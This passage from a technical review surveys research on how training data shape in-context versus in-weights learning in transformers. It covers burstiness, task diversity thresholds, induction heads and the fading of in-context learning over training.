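A network has the capacity for both abilities, so the trade-off between them needs an explanation. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the main effects in a much simpler network with two attention layers and a small classifier, using random vectors instead of images and only 32 labels. Burstiness, more classes and more variation within classes all favored in-context learning, and a Zipf exponent of 1 again allowed both.

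Reddy proposes that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds. Gradient descent changes weights only to reduce the remaining error, so once one solution has brought the loss close to zero, the other stops improving. More classes or more variation slow down memorization, and extra copies of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning. At an exponent of 1, the network soon memorizes the common classes, but the rare ones keep the loss well above zero until the network learns to use the context, and memorization then stops.

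One of Reddy's experiments fits this account especially well. When some training sequences contained new classes with random labels and others had no useful information in the context, neither memorization nor in-context learning alone could remove the error, and the network learned both. But if even some of the ordinary training sequences were non-bursty, Reddy's network always ended up memorizing, whereas Chan and colleagues' network learned in context with a tenth of the sequences non-bursty.

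The in-context solution was an induction head, and it formed abruptly. Reddy explains why with a simplified formula. Let $p$ be how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, and $m$ how strongly the query searches for a label whose item matches it. With $N$ pairs in the context, the share of the query's attention that reaches the correct label is

$$A=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

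With eight pairs and both strengths at 0, the correct label gets 6% of the attention. Raising $m$ alone to 5 increases this to only 10%, and raising $p$ alone does nothing. With both at 5, the correct label gets 88%. Each half of the circuit has little effect without the other, so progress is slow at first and then sudden.

The classifier must also learn to read labels from the attention layers. It learns this during the slow phase, when the network learns to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. Reddy removed this phase by using only eight labels and showing all of them in every context, so restricting guesses to the labels in the context gave no advantage. Only two of six networks then learned in context. A simplified model whose attention depended only on $p$ and $m$ reproduced all the effects of the data, which strongly suggests that these effects come from the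 formation of the induction head.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived part of this competition mathematically for a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Suppose that a share $f_r$ of queries concern items too rare to memorize, and that a share $f_v$ of the other queries have an answer in the current context that differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual answers, the average gradient that builds the induction head shrinks by the factor

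$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so memorization has removed about four-fifths of the training signal for in-context learning. The formula accounts for two of Chan and colleagues' findings, since rare classes raise $f_r$ and multiple labels raise $f_v$. Musat and colleagues also proved that burstiness increases the gradient, making it about $b$ times as large when the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context.

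In their model, memorization comes first and delays in-context learning, while some of Chan and colleagues' networks learned in context before they memorized. These results can largely be reconciled, because the idealized model can strengthen all its stored associations at once by changing a single number, while a network that has to learn hundreds of handwritten characters one by one memorizes much more slowly.

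### Repetition and rare tasks

The effect of repetition on speed also appears when there is nothing to gain from memorizing. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied tasks in which only a few of the tokens in the context matter. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the relevant tokens barely affect the output and the network gets little signal to attend to them. In a simplified model with $T$ tokens of dimension $d$, the time before learning takes off is roughly proportional to

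$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of times the relevant token appears. Showing it twice halves the wait.

They then trained transformers to recall arbitrary pairs from the context, a task that an induction head solves. Repetition within a context made the ability appear up to four times sooner. Making two particular tokens more common across the whole training set made it appear up to twice as soon. Both gains held on test data without repetition.

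Too much repetition, however, could lead networks to learn a shortcut that did badly when nothing repeated. If the query's pair appears several times, outputting the most frequent value is often correct. The distractor class in Chan and colleagues' sequences prevents this shortcut from working. Networks trained on bursty data can thus learn a poor way of using the context unless the data also contain cases in which it fails.

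Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found another trade-off, this time in how far the training tasks should spread. A heavy-tailed distribution includes extreme tasks more often than a bell curve does. The theory starts from the ideal Bayesian predictor. If $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the training density at the current task and the context contains $T$ examples, the bound on the predictor's error has a term proportional to

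$$\frac{\log\left(1/\pi(\theta^*)\right)}{T}$$

The rarer the task was in training, the more examples the predictor needs to identify it. For tasks far from the center of the training distribution, the numerator grows with the square of the distance if that distribution is a bell curve, but only with the logarithm of the distance if it is a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. If the training distribution has zero density at the task, the error may not vanish no matter how many examples the predictor sees.

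Heavy tails also have a disadvantage when training tasks are limited. A small sample represents a heavy-tailed distribution poorly, so low error on the training tasks less reliably predicts low error on new ones. In tests on linear regression, Azizian and Hasan kept the variance of the training distributions equal and changed only the tails. With unlimited training tasks, the bell curve gave the best results on test tasks close to the training average, and heavy tails did better on distant ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

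They see the same trade-off in Chan and colleagues' finding that skew helps only up to a point. The parallel is loose, because a Zipfian tail consists of rare classes, while the tail in the regression tests consists of tasks with unusually large coefficients. In-context learning at high Zipf exponents probably failed because rare classes barely appeared in training, which is a different problem from having too few training tasks.

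### Stored or in-context knowledge in language models

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) looked for a similar competition in language models. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were on the question's subject. Models trained with more documents on the subject did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but they did worse without documents and were misled more often by documents that supported a wrong answer. Because the number of documents never changed, the difference comes from their relevance rather than the length of the prompt.

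The same researchers trained small transformers from scratch on simple rules and varied the number of examples in the context. For operations on bits and strings, more examples made the networks rely more on the context, so much that they followed examples of a wrong rule. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference. The researchers suggest that networks learn to rely on the context only where this is a simpler solution than memorizing, which agrees with Reddy's account.

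*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of repetition, inconsistency and skew in training data. The study found that models use stored knowledge for facts they hold with high confidence and the context for new items. This resembles the division between common and rare classes at a Zipf exponent of 1.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contexts with altered information changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often, such as the holder of an office. Chan and colleagues' experiments would suggest the opposite, because characters with several labels made the network rely more on the context. One possible reason for the difference is that the context in their bursty sequences always showed the correct label, whereas two documents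 in ordinary text can disagree about a changing fact without either showing which is correct.

### From labelled images to text

Chan and colleagues' networks had fewer than a million weights, and figures such as 1,600 classes or 90% bursty sequences are specific to that setup. Using the same image task, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, found that increasing the width of the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 almost eliminated in-context learning and greatly improved memorization, with the transformer itself unchanged. Transformers with 12 layers learned more in context and memorized less than those with four. The researchers also built a network that processes the context and the query separately, and it kept both abilities under training conditions in which standard transformers lost one. The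 trade-off therefore depends partly on the architecture, and one cannot predict from the data alone which solution a network will learn.

The format is also much more regular than ordinary text. Every image has a label right after it, and the network learns only from its prediction for the query, whereas a language model learns from every token and nothing in a document marks which earlier passages are examples of the current task. The in-context test also paired new image classes with labels the network had already seen in training, so the network never had to produce a new label. Chan and colleagues list symbolic inputs, next-token prediction and words whose meaning depends on context as things to try next.

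Many real prompts also require both kinds of learning at once. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model must infer from the context that the task is to name capitals, then retrieve "Rome" from its weights. Huang and Lee (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with a ready-made store of facts can learn to do this from very few fine-tuning examples. Chan and colleagues' tests can't measure this combined skill because they score copying from the context and recall from the weights separately.

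## How many training tasks does a model need before it can learn new ones?

Burstiness and similar statistics affect whether a network learns to use its context. A network that does use it may only be identifying which of its training tasks the context comes from, as the ideal two-coin predictor does. Garg and colleagues did not train their networks on a fixed list of tasks, but real training data contain a limited number of tasks, and a model trained on them may or may not learn to perform new ones.

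### In-context learning as finding a familiar task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model uses its prompt to identify a task from pretraining, which they call a concept. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and a model predicts these details better if it infers that the text is a biography. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian is evidence for the same concept, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

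This is the Bayesian averaging over tasks that Ortega and colleagues derived, with one complication. Prompts look odd compared with pretraining text, because no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can tolerate this. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ some other concept, and $S_n$ a prompt with $n$ examples. How well $\theta$ explains the prompt and the query $x$, relative to $\theta^*$, is

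$$\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}=e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

where $r_n$ is the average evidence per example in favor of $\theta$. If each example reveals more about the concept than the odd jumps between examples obscure, $r_n$ settles at a negative value and the wrong concept loses weight exponentially. At $r_n=-0.5$, ten examples cut the ratio to less than 1%. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. The proof assumes that $\theta^*$ is one of the pretraining concepts.

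To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from a mixture of five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each one. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a four-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer transformer 85%, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, 96%. Extra examples did not help models trained on a single concept. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

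Failure on new concepts fits the theory, but training on only five concepts does little to make a model learn anything more general. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the theory also describes a result that is harder to reconcile with it. GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from examples to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task unlikely to have appeared in its pretraining data. The post suggests that a concept may combine several parts, such as a format and a meaning, so a model could recognize a new combination of familiar parts. This is hard to check on a language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data.

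### A test with a known list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built their training data from such a list. Each task was a linear function of eight numbers, defined by a vector $w$ of eight coefficients. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ of these vectors, sampling each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training prompt used one vector from the list, so tasks recurred across prompts, but each prompt had 16 new inputs $x$. The outputs were $y=w^\top x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$.

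The advantage of this setup is that the ideal predictors have exact formulas. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is on the list. After $n$ examples, it estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)},\qquad E_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2$$

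Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the examples, so tasks that fit better get more weight. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks.

The generalizing predictor assumes that the task could be any vector from the bell curve. In this setting it is ridge regression, which Akyürek and colleagues also found to match their transformers on noisy data:

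$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ now lists all their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Both predictors multiply their estimate by the query to get an answer.

An example with one coefficient shows how much the memorizing predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose training contained only the tasks $w=-1$ and $w=+1$, with noise variance 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new task, $w=0.5$, and starts with the example $x=1$, $y=0.5$. On this example, task $+1$ has a squared error of 0.25 and task $-1$ has 2.25. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ gives exponents of −0.5 and −4.5, so task $+1$ gets $e^4$, or about 55, times as much weight. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates $w$ as about 0.96, while ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

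| Task behind the prompt | Examples | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, $w=0.5$ | One ($x=1$, $y=0.5$) | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| New, $w=0.5$ | Ten identical | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| From training, $w=1$ | One ($x=1$, $y=1$) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| From training, $w=1$ | Ten identical | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the new task, more examples push the memorizing predictor toward a wrong answer, because it relies increasingly on whichever of its two memorized tasks fits the examples better, and neither is correct. On the training task, it is right after very few examples, while ridge regression needs more. Training rewards only performance on training tasks, so it always favors the memorizing predictor.

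### The task diversity threshold

The main model in these experiments was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, it performed like the memorizing predictor, close to optimal on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved toward ridge regression, and with about 32,000 it performed as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

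Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of training prompts while keeping the same tasks. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts made the model more like the memorizing predictor. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, they made it more like ridge regression, even on prompts from training tasks. If the model had failed to memorize a long list of tasks only because it had too little practice on each, the extra prompts should have moved every model toward the memorizing predictor.

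When a training set has 10,000 tasks, adding more examples of those tasks makes the model worse at learning new ones, but when it has 40,000, adding more examples makes the model better at it. The task diversity threshold is the number of tasks, between these two, at which the effect reverses. Doubling the number of training steps had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of prompts per step, and it gave the same threshold.

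A smaller transformer with four layers had its threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks (2,048 and 4,096), and eight times as much training data did not change it. Below the threshold, training usually brought the small model closer to ridge regression for a while and then further away. The step at which it turned away grew roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of training tasks, so quadrupling the tasks about doubled the steps needed to reach it. Beyond $2^{10}$ tasks, no turning point appeared within two million steps. No finite experiment can rule out a later one, and researchers still dispute whether the threshold is permanent.

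The researchers also tested tasks between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model did much worse than ridge regression at the midpoint, but with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression along the whole path. They then drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a bell curve. The threshold stayed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it the model performed nearly as well as one trained on an unlimited supply of such tasks. So above the threshold, the model had learned the distribution that the training tasks came from, even though it had seen only a finite sample.

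### What moves the threshold

The threshold rose with the number of coefficients, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 coefficients to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, though the larger problems also used a larger model and longer prompts. Three values, each known only to within a factor of two, can't establish an exact law, but the threshold grew far more slowly than the number of tasks the memorizing predictor would need. That predictor does well on new tasks only if some training task lies close to each of them. Covering just four values per coefficient takes $4^8$, or about 65,000, tasks with 8 coefficients and more than $10^{19}$ with 32. When Raventós and colleagues trained on about a million tasks, the transformer was as close to ridge regression with 32 coefficients as with 8, while the memorizing predictor was further from ridge regression with 32.

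Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, lowered the threshold. But models with stronger weight decay matched ridge regression less closely above the threshold. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, while widening the main transformer had no effect. A plausible reason is that a network with more capacity can store more tasks, up to a point where other limits matter more.

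The same number of tasks can therefore be above a smaller model's threshold but below a larger model's. With $2^{13}$ tasks, more data would make the four-layer model better at new tasks and the eight-layer model worse. The smaller model's predictions were less accurate even above its threshold, though, so it isn't the better learner overall.

### Why beating the memorizing predictor matters

A network with the lowest possible training loss would match the memorizing predictor. Even with 32,768 training tasks, that predictor does clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, because that many tasks are still sparse in eight dimensions. A typical new task is a vector about 2.8 units long, and the nearest training task is nearly one unit away from it. By the end of the prompt, ridge regression's estimate is typically within about half a unit of the new task.

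The transformer therefore learns new tasks *because* it fails to reach the lowest possible training loss. Its loss would be lower if it considered only the training tasks, but it behaves as if any task from the bell curve were possible. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, can't fully explain in-context learning. The term "non-Bayesian" in their title applies only to inference over the training tasks, since ridge regression is itself the Bayesian predictor for the whole bell curve.

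A simpler explanation would be that the network does memorize the list, but imprecisely. Blurred memories of 10,000 tasks could fill the gaps between them. To test this, the researchers replaced each training task in the memorizing predictor with a small bell-shaped cloud of possible tasks around it:

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal N\!\left(w;\,w^{(i)},\,\epsilon^2 I\right)$$

When the width $\epsilon$ is zero, this is the original memorizing predictor, and when $\epsilon$ is very large, it allows coefficients far bigger than any real task has. For each list length, the researchers chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage the transformer did not have. The transformer still did better from $2^{13}$ tasks onward.

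This is good evidence against uniform blurring, in which the network remembers every task equally badly and in every direction. Limited storage could still help in some less regular way. The researchers suspect that training itself favors certain solutions, which would act somewhat like weight decay. They also averaged the weights of small models trained on finite lists of tasks with those of models trained on unlimited tasks. With $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the averaged network had only a slightly higher training loss than the two originals. With shorter lists its loss was much higher, which suggests that the models trained on those lists had found a different kind of solution from the models trained on unlimited tasks.

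### The same transitions in image classification

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found such transitions in a setting with no exact formulas. They made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images with a different random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. The transformer read a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

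With few tasks, the network labelled images correctly from the first one and did not improve during the series, because it had memorized how each task scrambled and labelled the digits. With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on tasks from training. This is the behavior Xie and colleagues describe, since the examples only help the network recognize which known task it has been given. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, the network also improved on new scramblings, and even on images from other collections.

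Kirsch and colleagues compared this transformer, which had trained only on tasks made from digits, with a network that learned each test task from scratch by gradient descent. After 99 examples, their accuracies were as follows, where guessing would score about 10%:

| Test images | Transformer, from context | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, new scramblings | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62% | 51% |
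| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% |
| Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% |

Learning to classify clothing after training on digits is a bigger step than learning another linear function. But the task kept the same form, with scrambled images of a fixed size sorted into ten classes, and accuracy on photographs was only slightly above chance.

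Model size seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. In the image experiments, only sufficiently large transformers generalized, whereas in the regression experiments a larger model needed more tasks. The findings are compatible if a network needs a certain capacity to carry out the general method and capacity beyond that makes memorizing easier. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the amount of information a network could carry forward from earlier examples predicted success better than its number of weights did. An LSTM, which must store everything it has read in a fixed-size memory, reached only 25% on the digits.

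A very large number of tasks caused a different problem. Training stalled on a plateau, in one case for about 35,000 steps, and the plateau grew longer as the number of tasks increased. Some networks trained on many tasks learned nothing useful within the 50,000 steps that the researchers allowed. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using the same fixed label order for part of every batch removed it, and the network first memorized that part and then learned the general method. A training set can therefore have enough tasks to favor a general method but be too varied for a network to find that method in the time available.

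### Where a threshold could come from

The regression experiments measured the threshold but did not give a formula for it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives one for a simpler kind of data, consisting of $N$ artificial documents that each have one of $D$ topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary, and each document contains $T$ words drawn independently from its topic.

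The generalizing predictor makes the best prediction for a new topic. After $t$ words, it gives each word the probability (times seen + 1) / ($t$ + $K$), which extends the rule for coins with evenly spread biases. The memorizing predictor stores the $D$ topics and infers which one the document has.

The two differ in how many numbers a learner must estimate from the data. Memorizing requires about $DK$ numbers, one for each word in each topic. The general rule is a fixed way of turning word counts into probabilities, and a learner that starts without it has to estimate about $K^2$ numbers, however many topics exist. With $NT$ training words, the extra loss from imperfect estimates is about

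$$\frac{DK}{2NT}\ \text{ for memorizing},\qquad \frac{K^2}{2NT}\ \text{ for the general rule}$$

The general rule becomes useful once its extra loss is smaller than $G$, the amount by which the perfect rule beats giving every word the same probability. That takes $K^2/2G$ training words. Memorizing becomes possible at around $DK$ training words, so the general rule comes first if

$$D\gg\frac{K}{2G}$$

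For a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the right-hand side is roughly 70 topics. One-layer transformers needed about as much data as the theory predicts for each solution, although the theory has no adjustable constants.

Unlike the threshold in the regression experiments, this one determines only which solution the network learns first. Even when there were many topics, Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers went on to memorize them and became worse at new ones, given enough documents.

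Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, separate the two meanings in a single experiment. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the current item sets the probabilities for the next one. Early in training, a two-layer transformer learned a crude general method, which predicts each item from how often it has appeared so far in the sequence. The model needed more than about 94 training chains to go on to learn the best general method, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current item. It would need about 7,000 to never replace that method with memorization. The researchers estimated the higher number by extrapolating how much longer memorization took as they added chains. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues is closer in meaning to the higher number, since they defined it by what happens as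 training data increase. Such differences in definition are one reason figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

In other recent theory, too, the number of tasks needed depends on how complex the task family is. In the mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Inputs with more dimensions require more tasks for the same accuracy. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) bounds the error for a broad class of nonlinear families. The number of tasks required depends on the family's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its tasks differ. A family of functions with 1,000 coefficients may have an intrinsic dimension of only three if three settings determine all the coefficients.

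The transformer constructed in that proof works much like the process described in Xie and colleagues' theory. It compares the prompt with a set of reference functions and combines the outputs of those that fit. A method that only locates familiar tasks can therefore handle new ones if the task family is simple enough for the reference functions to cover it.

Training on more tasks can also make a model less accurate on those tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) raised the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 but kept the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million, so each task got fewer prompts. The gap in accuracy between training tasks and new tasks narrowed. In a learner with fixed internal features, this was partly because accuracy on the training tasks fell, whereas in a learner that adapted its features, nearly all of the narrowing came from improvement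 on new tasks.

### New tasks from a familiar family

In nearly all of these experiments, a "new" task is an unseen member of a family that the model trained on. Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same normal distribution, so the test vectors were new but still defined linear functions of eight inputs with coefficients of the usual size. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls success on such vectors true in-context learning and classes it as generalization outside the training distribution. That is correct only if "training distribution" means the finite list of training tasks rather than the normal distribution they were drawn from. Crossing the threshold is not evidence that a model can fit other kinds of functions, such as sine waves.

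The term "task diversity" adds to the confusion. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that some researchers use it for the number of tasks from one family and others for the number of families. The threshold concerns only the number of tasks within a family, but mixing families also affects training. When Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model on three kinds of regression together, its loss dropped sooner than when it trained on any one of them alone. Neither number measures how widely the tasks spread over the space of possible tasks, and even a large set of tasks can leave whole directions of that space uncovered.

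In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on between 1 and 16 different kinds of task about whole numbers, such as addition, multiplication and reversing digits. They then fine-tuned each network on 20 examples of a new task, which was to give the number before a given one. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this tests transfer through the weights rather than in-context learning.

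After fine-tuning on a new task, a transformer trained on eight tasks reached 72% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for one trained on four. But only the eight-task list included a closely related task, giving the *next* number. Without that task, accuracy fell to 17%. A transformer trained on all 16 tasks reached only 21%. It had less training on each task because the total amount of training was the same for every list, and doubling that total raised its accuracy to 36%. None of the eight tasks was as closely related to sorting, and accuracy on sorting after fine-tuning was zero.

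Meng and colleagues did find that more tasks gave transformers richer internal representations. Their probes recovered properties of numbers that no training task had covered more accurately from the 16-task transformer than from the single-task one. Yet the networks often could not use this information after 20 examples. With so few and such varied tasks, the choice of training tasks mattered more than their number.

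Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language model's large body of training text into tasks, so nobody can yet say how many tasks the model has trained on or whether that number is above or below a threshold.

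## Does in-context learning last as training continues?

Some of the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on short lists of tasks got better at new tasks for a while and then got worse. Singh and colleagues found a similar reversal in the image task of Chan and colleagues. They called it transience, meaning that in-context learning appears and then fades within one training run. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so a developer can't detect the fading from the loss alone.

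### A hundred times more training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning in their burstiest runs showed no sign of decline. Singh and colleagues trained a similar 12-layer transformer on the same 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps, and made every training sequence bursty. Some decline could be expected in the earlier runs that included non-bursty sequences, because copying from the context can't answer a query whose character doesn't appear there. In the new runs, the context always contained the answer, so a network could get every training sequence right without memorizing any labels.

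In-context learning disappeared anyway. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly climbed. Repeated exposure to the same sequences can't be the cause, because more than $10^{27}$ different sequences were possible and the network was trained on fewer than two billion.

The researchers then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
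|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect (lower with 18 layers than with 12) | About the same |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | None, because in-context learning never appeared | – |
| Language-model token embeddings instead of images | Lower and earlier | Faster |

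With the dataset held at 256,000 images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160, perhaps because each class appeared less often. A Zipf exponent of 1 allowed both in-context and in-weights learning in one network, as Chan and colleagues had found, but only if training stopped before in-context learning faded.

The researchers took token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model, from four LLaMA models and grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. One class held tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and the French "Espagne". In-context learning was harder to obtain with these inputs, and it never appeared from one random starting point. Whenever it did appear, it later faded. This experiment provides little evidence about ordinary text because the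 sequences still consisted of items and labels.

### Penalizing large weights

The most effective remedy in these experiments was L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

As $\lambda$ increased, the decline in in-context learning slowed and then disappeared, at least for as long as the researchers trained. In-weights learning faded instead, which suggests that the copying solution needs smaller weights than a memorized list of labels does. But with $\lambda$ above 0.0001, in-context learning was transient again, and the network didn't memorize the labels either.

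When Singh and colleagues applied the penalty only to the attention layers' weights, in-context learning still faded. Penalizing only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder preserved it much better. Earlier research had located stored facts in the feed-forward layers, so the penalty seems to work by discouraging memorization.

The results for wider networks also suggest that the two solutions compete. To test whether wider networks are simply better at in-context learning, the researchers trained networks on sequences that only one kind of learning could solve. Extra width consistently helped with memorizing but not with in-context learning, so its benefit on the mixed task probably came from giving the two solutions more room.

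Competition doesn't explain why memorization replaces copying when copying already gives the right answers. Singh and colleagues suspected that the cause is attention. A softmax never puts all of its weight on the matching image, so copying leaves some uncertainty, and greater confidence still lowers the loss even after every answer is correct. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. If memorized labels allow slightly more confidence, gradient descent will keep moving the model toward using them.

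### The flipped-label test

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the mechanism in a smaller network with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The data had 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query, and one of the images always showed the same character as the query.

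Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The researchers used four tests, each with X as the query:

| Test | Context | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | Only the context can supply the answer 0 |
| In-weights learning | Two other characters with their usual labels | Only the weights can supply the answer 24 |
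| Context-constrained in-weights learning | Two other characters, one of them wrongly labelled 24 | The network can find 24 in the context, but only its weights link 24 to X |
| Flip | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 means that the network followed the context, and 24 that it used the pairing from training |

Except in the in-weights test, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two labels in the context, so guessing would score 50%.

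The flip test is the most informative because the labels in the context contradict the ones the network has stored, so its answer shows which it follows. The in-context test can show only that a network is still able to use new pairings, not whether it would use them when they conflict with what it has stored. Early in training, the network followed the context on nearly every flipped sequence. Later it followed each source about half the time, and by the end it almost always gave the label from training. The network had both abilities from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the shift happened during that time.

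A hybrid strategy, rather than ordinary memorization, replaced in-context learning. The researchers call it *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The context provides a shortlist of labels, and the weights determine which of them belongs to the query. Given X and the labels 24 and 31, the network picks 24, whichever images those labels are attached to, but it almost never produces 24 when the context contains only 31 and 57. On the third test, the final network was 98.7% accurate. When the correct label was missing from the context, its accuracy was only 0.08%, even after a run 16 times as long. Guessing among all the labels would score 0.008%.

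A test of in-weights learning that leaves out the correct label can therefore badly underestimate what a network has stored. Some additional runs in the 2023 experiments had already shown signs of this. In those runs, accuracy rose sooner when the correct label appeared beside an unrelated image, and the flip test showed the decline of in-context learning earlier than the standard test did.

### One circuit with two uses

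While in-context learning dominates, the network uses an induction circuit, in which first-layer heads link each label to the image before it. As the hybrid takes over, these heads attend to the label itself instead of that image. The second-layer heads hardly change and still search for the label that matches the query and copy it. Singh and colleagues believe the first layer now converts each label into something like a typical image of its class, though they could not verify this directly.

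In the flip test, X is labelled 25 and Y is labelled 24. Early in training, the position of 25 carries information about X, so it matches the query and the network outputs 25. Late in training, the position of 24 carries information about X, the character that usually goes with 24, so the network outputs 24.

The researchers confirmed this account by combining layers from different points in the same training run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning rose and fell almost as before, except at the very beginning. When they kept the first layer from one point and took the second layer from later ones, the behavior stopped changing, so the switch happens in the first layer.

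The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it later fades. When the researchers trained the same network on sequences with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, it made little progress for a long time. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the network had another way to solve the task. When the researchers gave the network the second layer from the end of the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned the reshuffled task quickly.

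That second layer had been through a period of in-context learning, which could have shaped it, so the researchers also tried second layers from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid could solve but in-context learning could not. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training run still enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. This suggests that a network learning the hybrid first builds a second layer that in-context learning can use, and that the layer later becomes too specialized.

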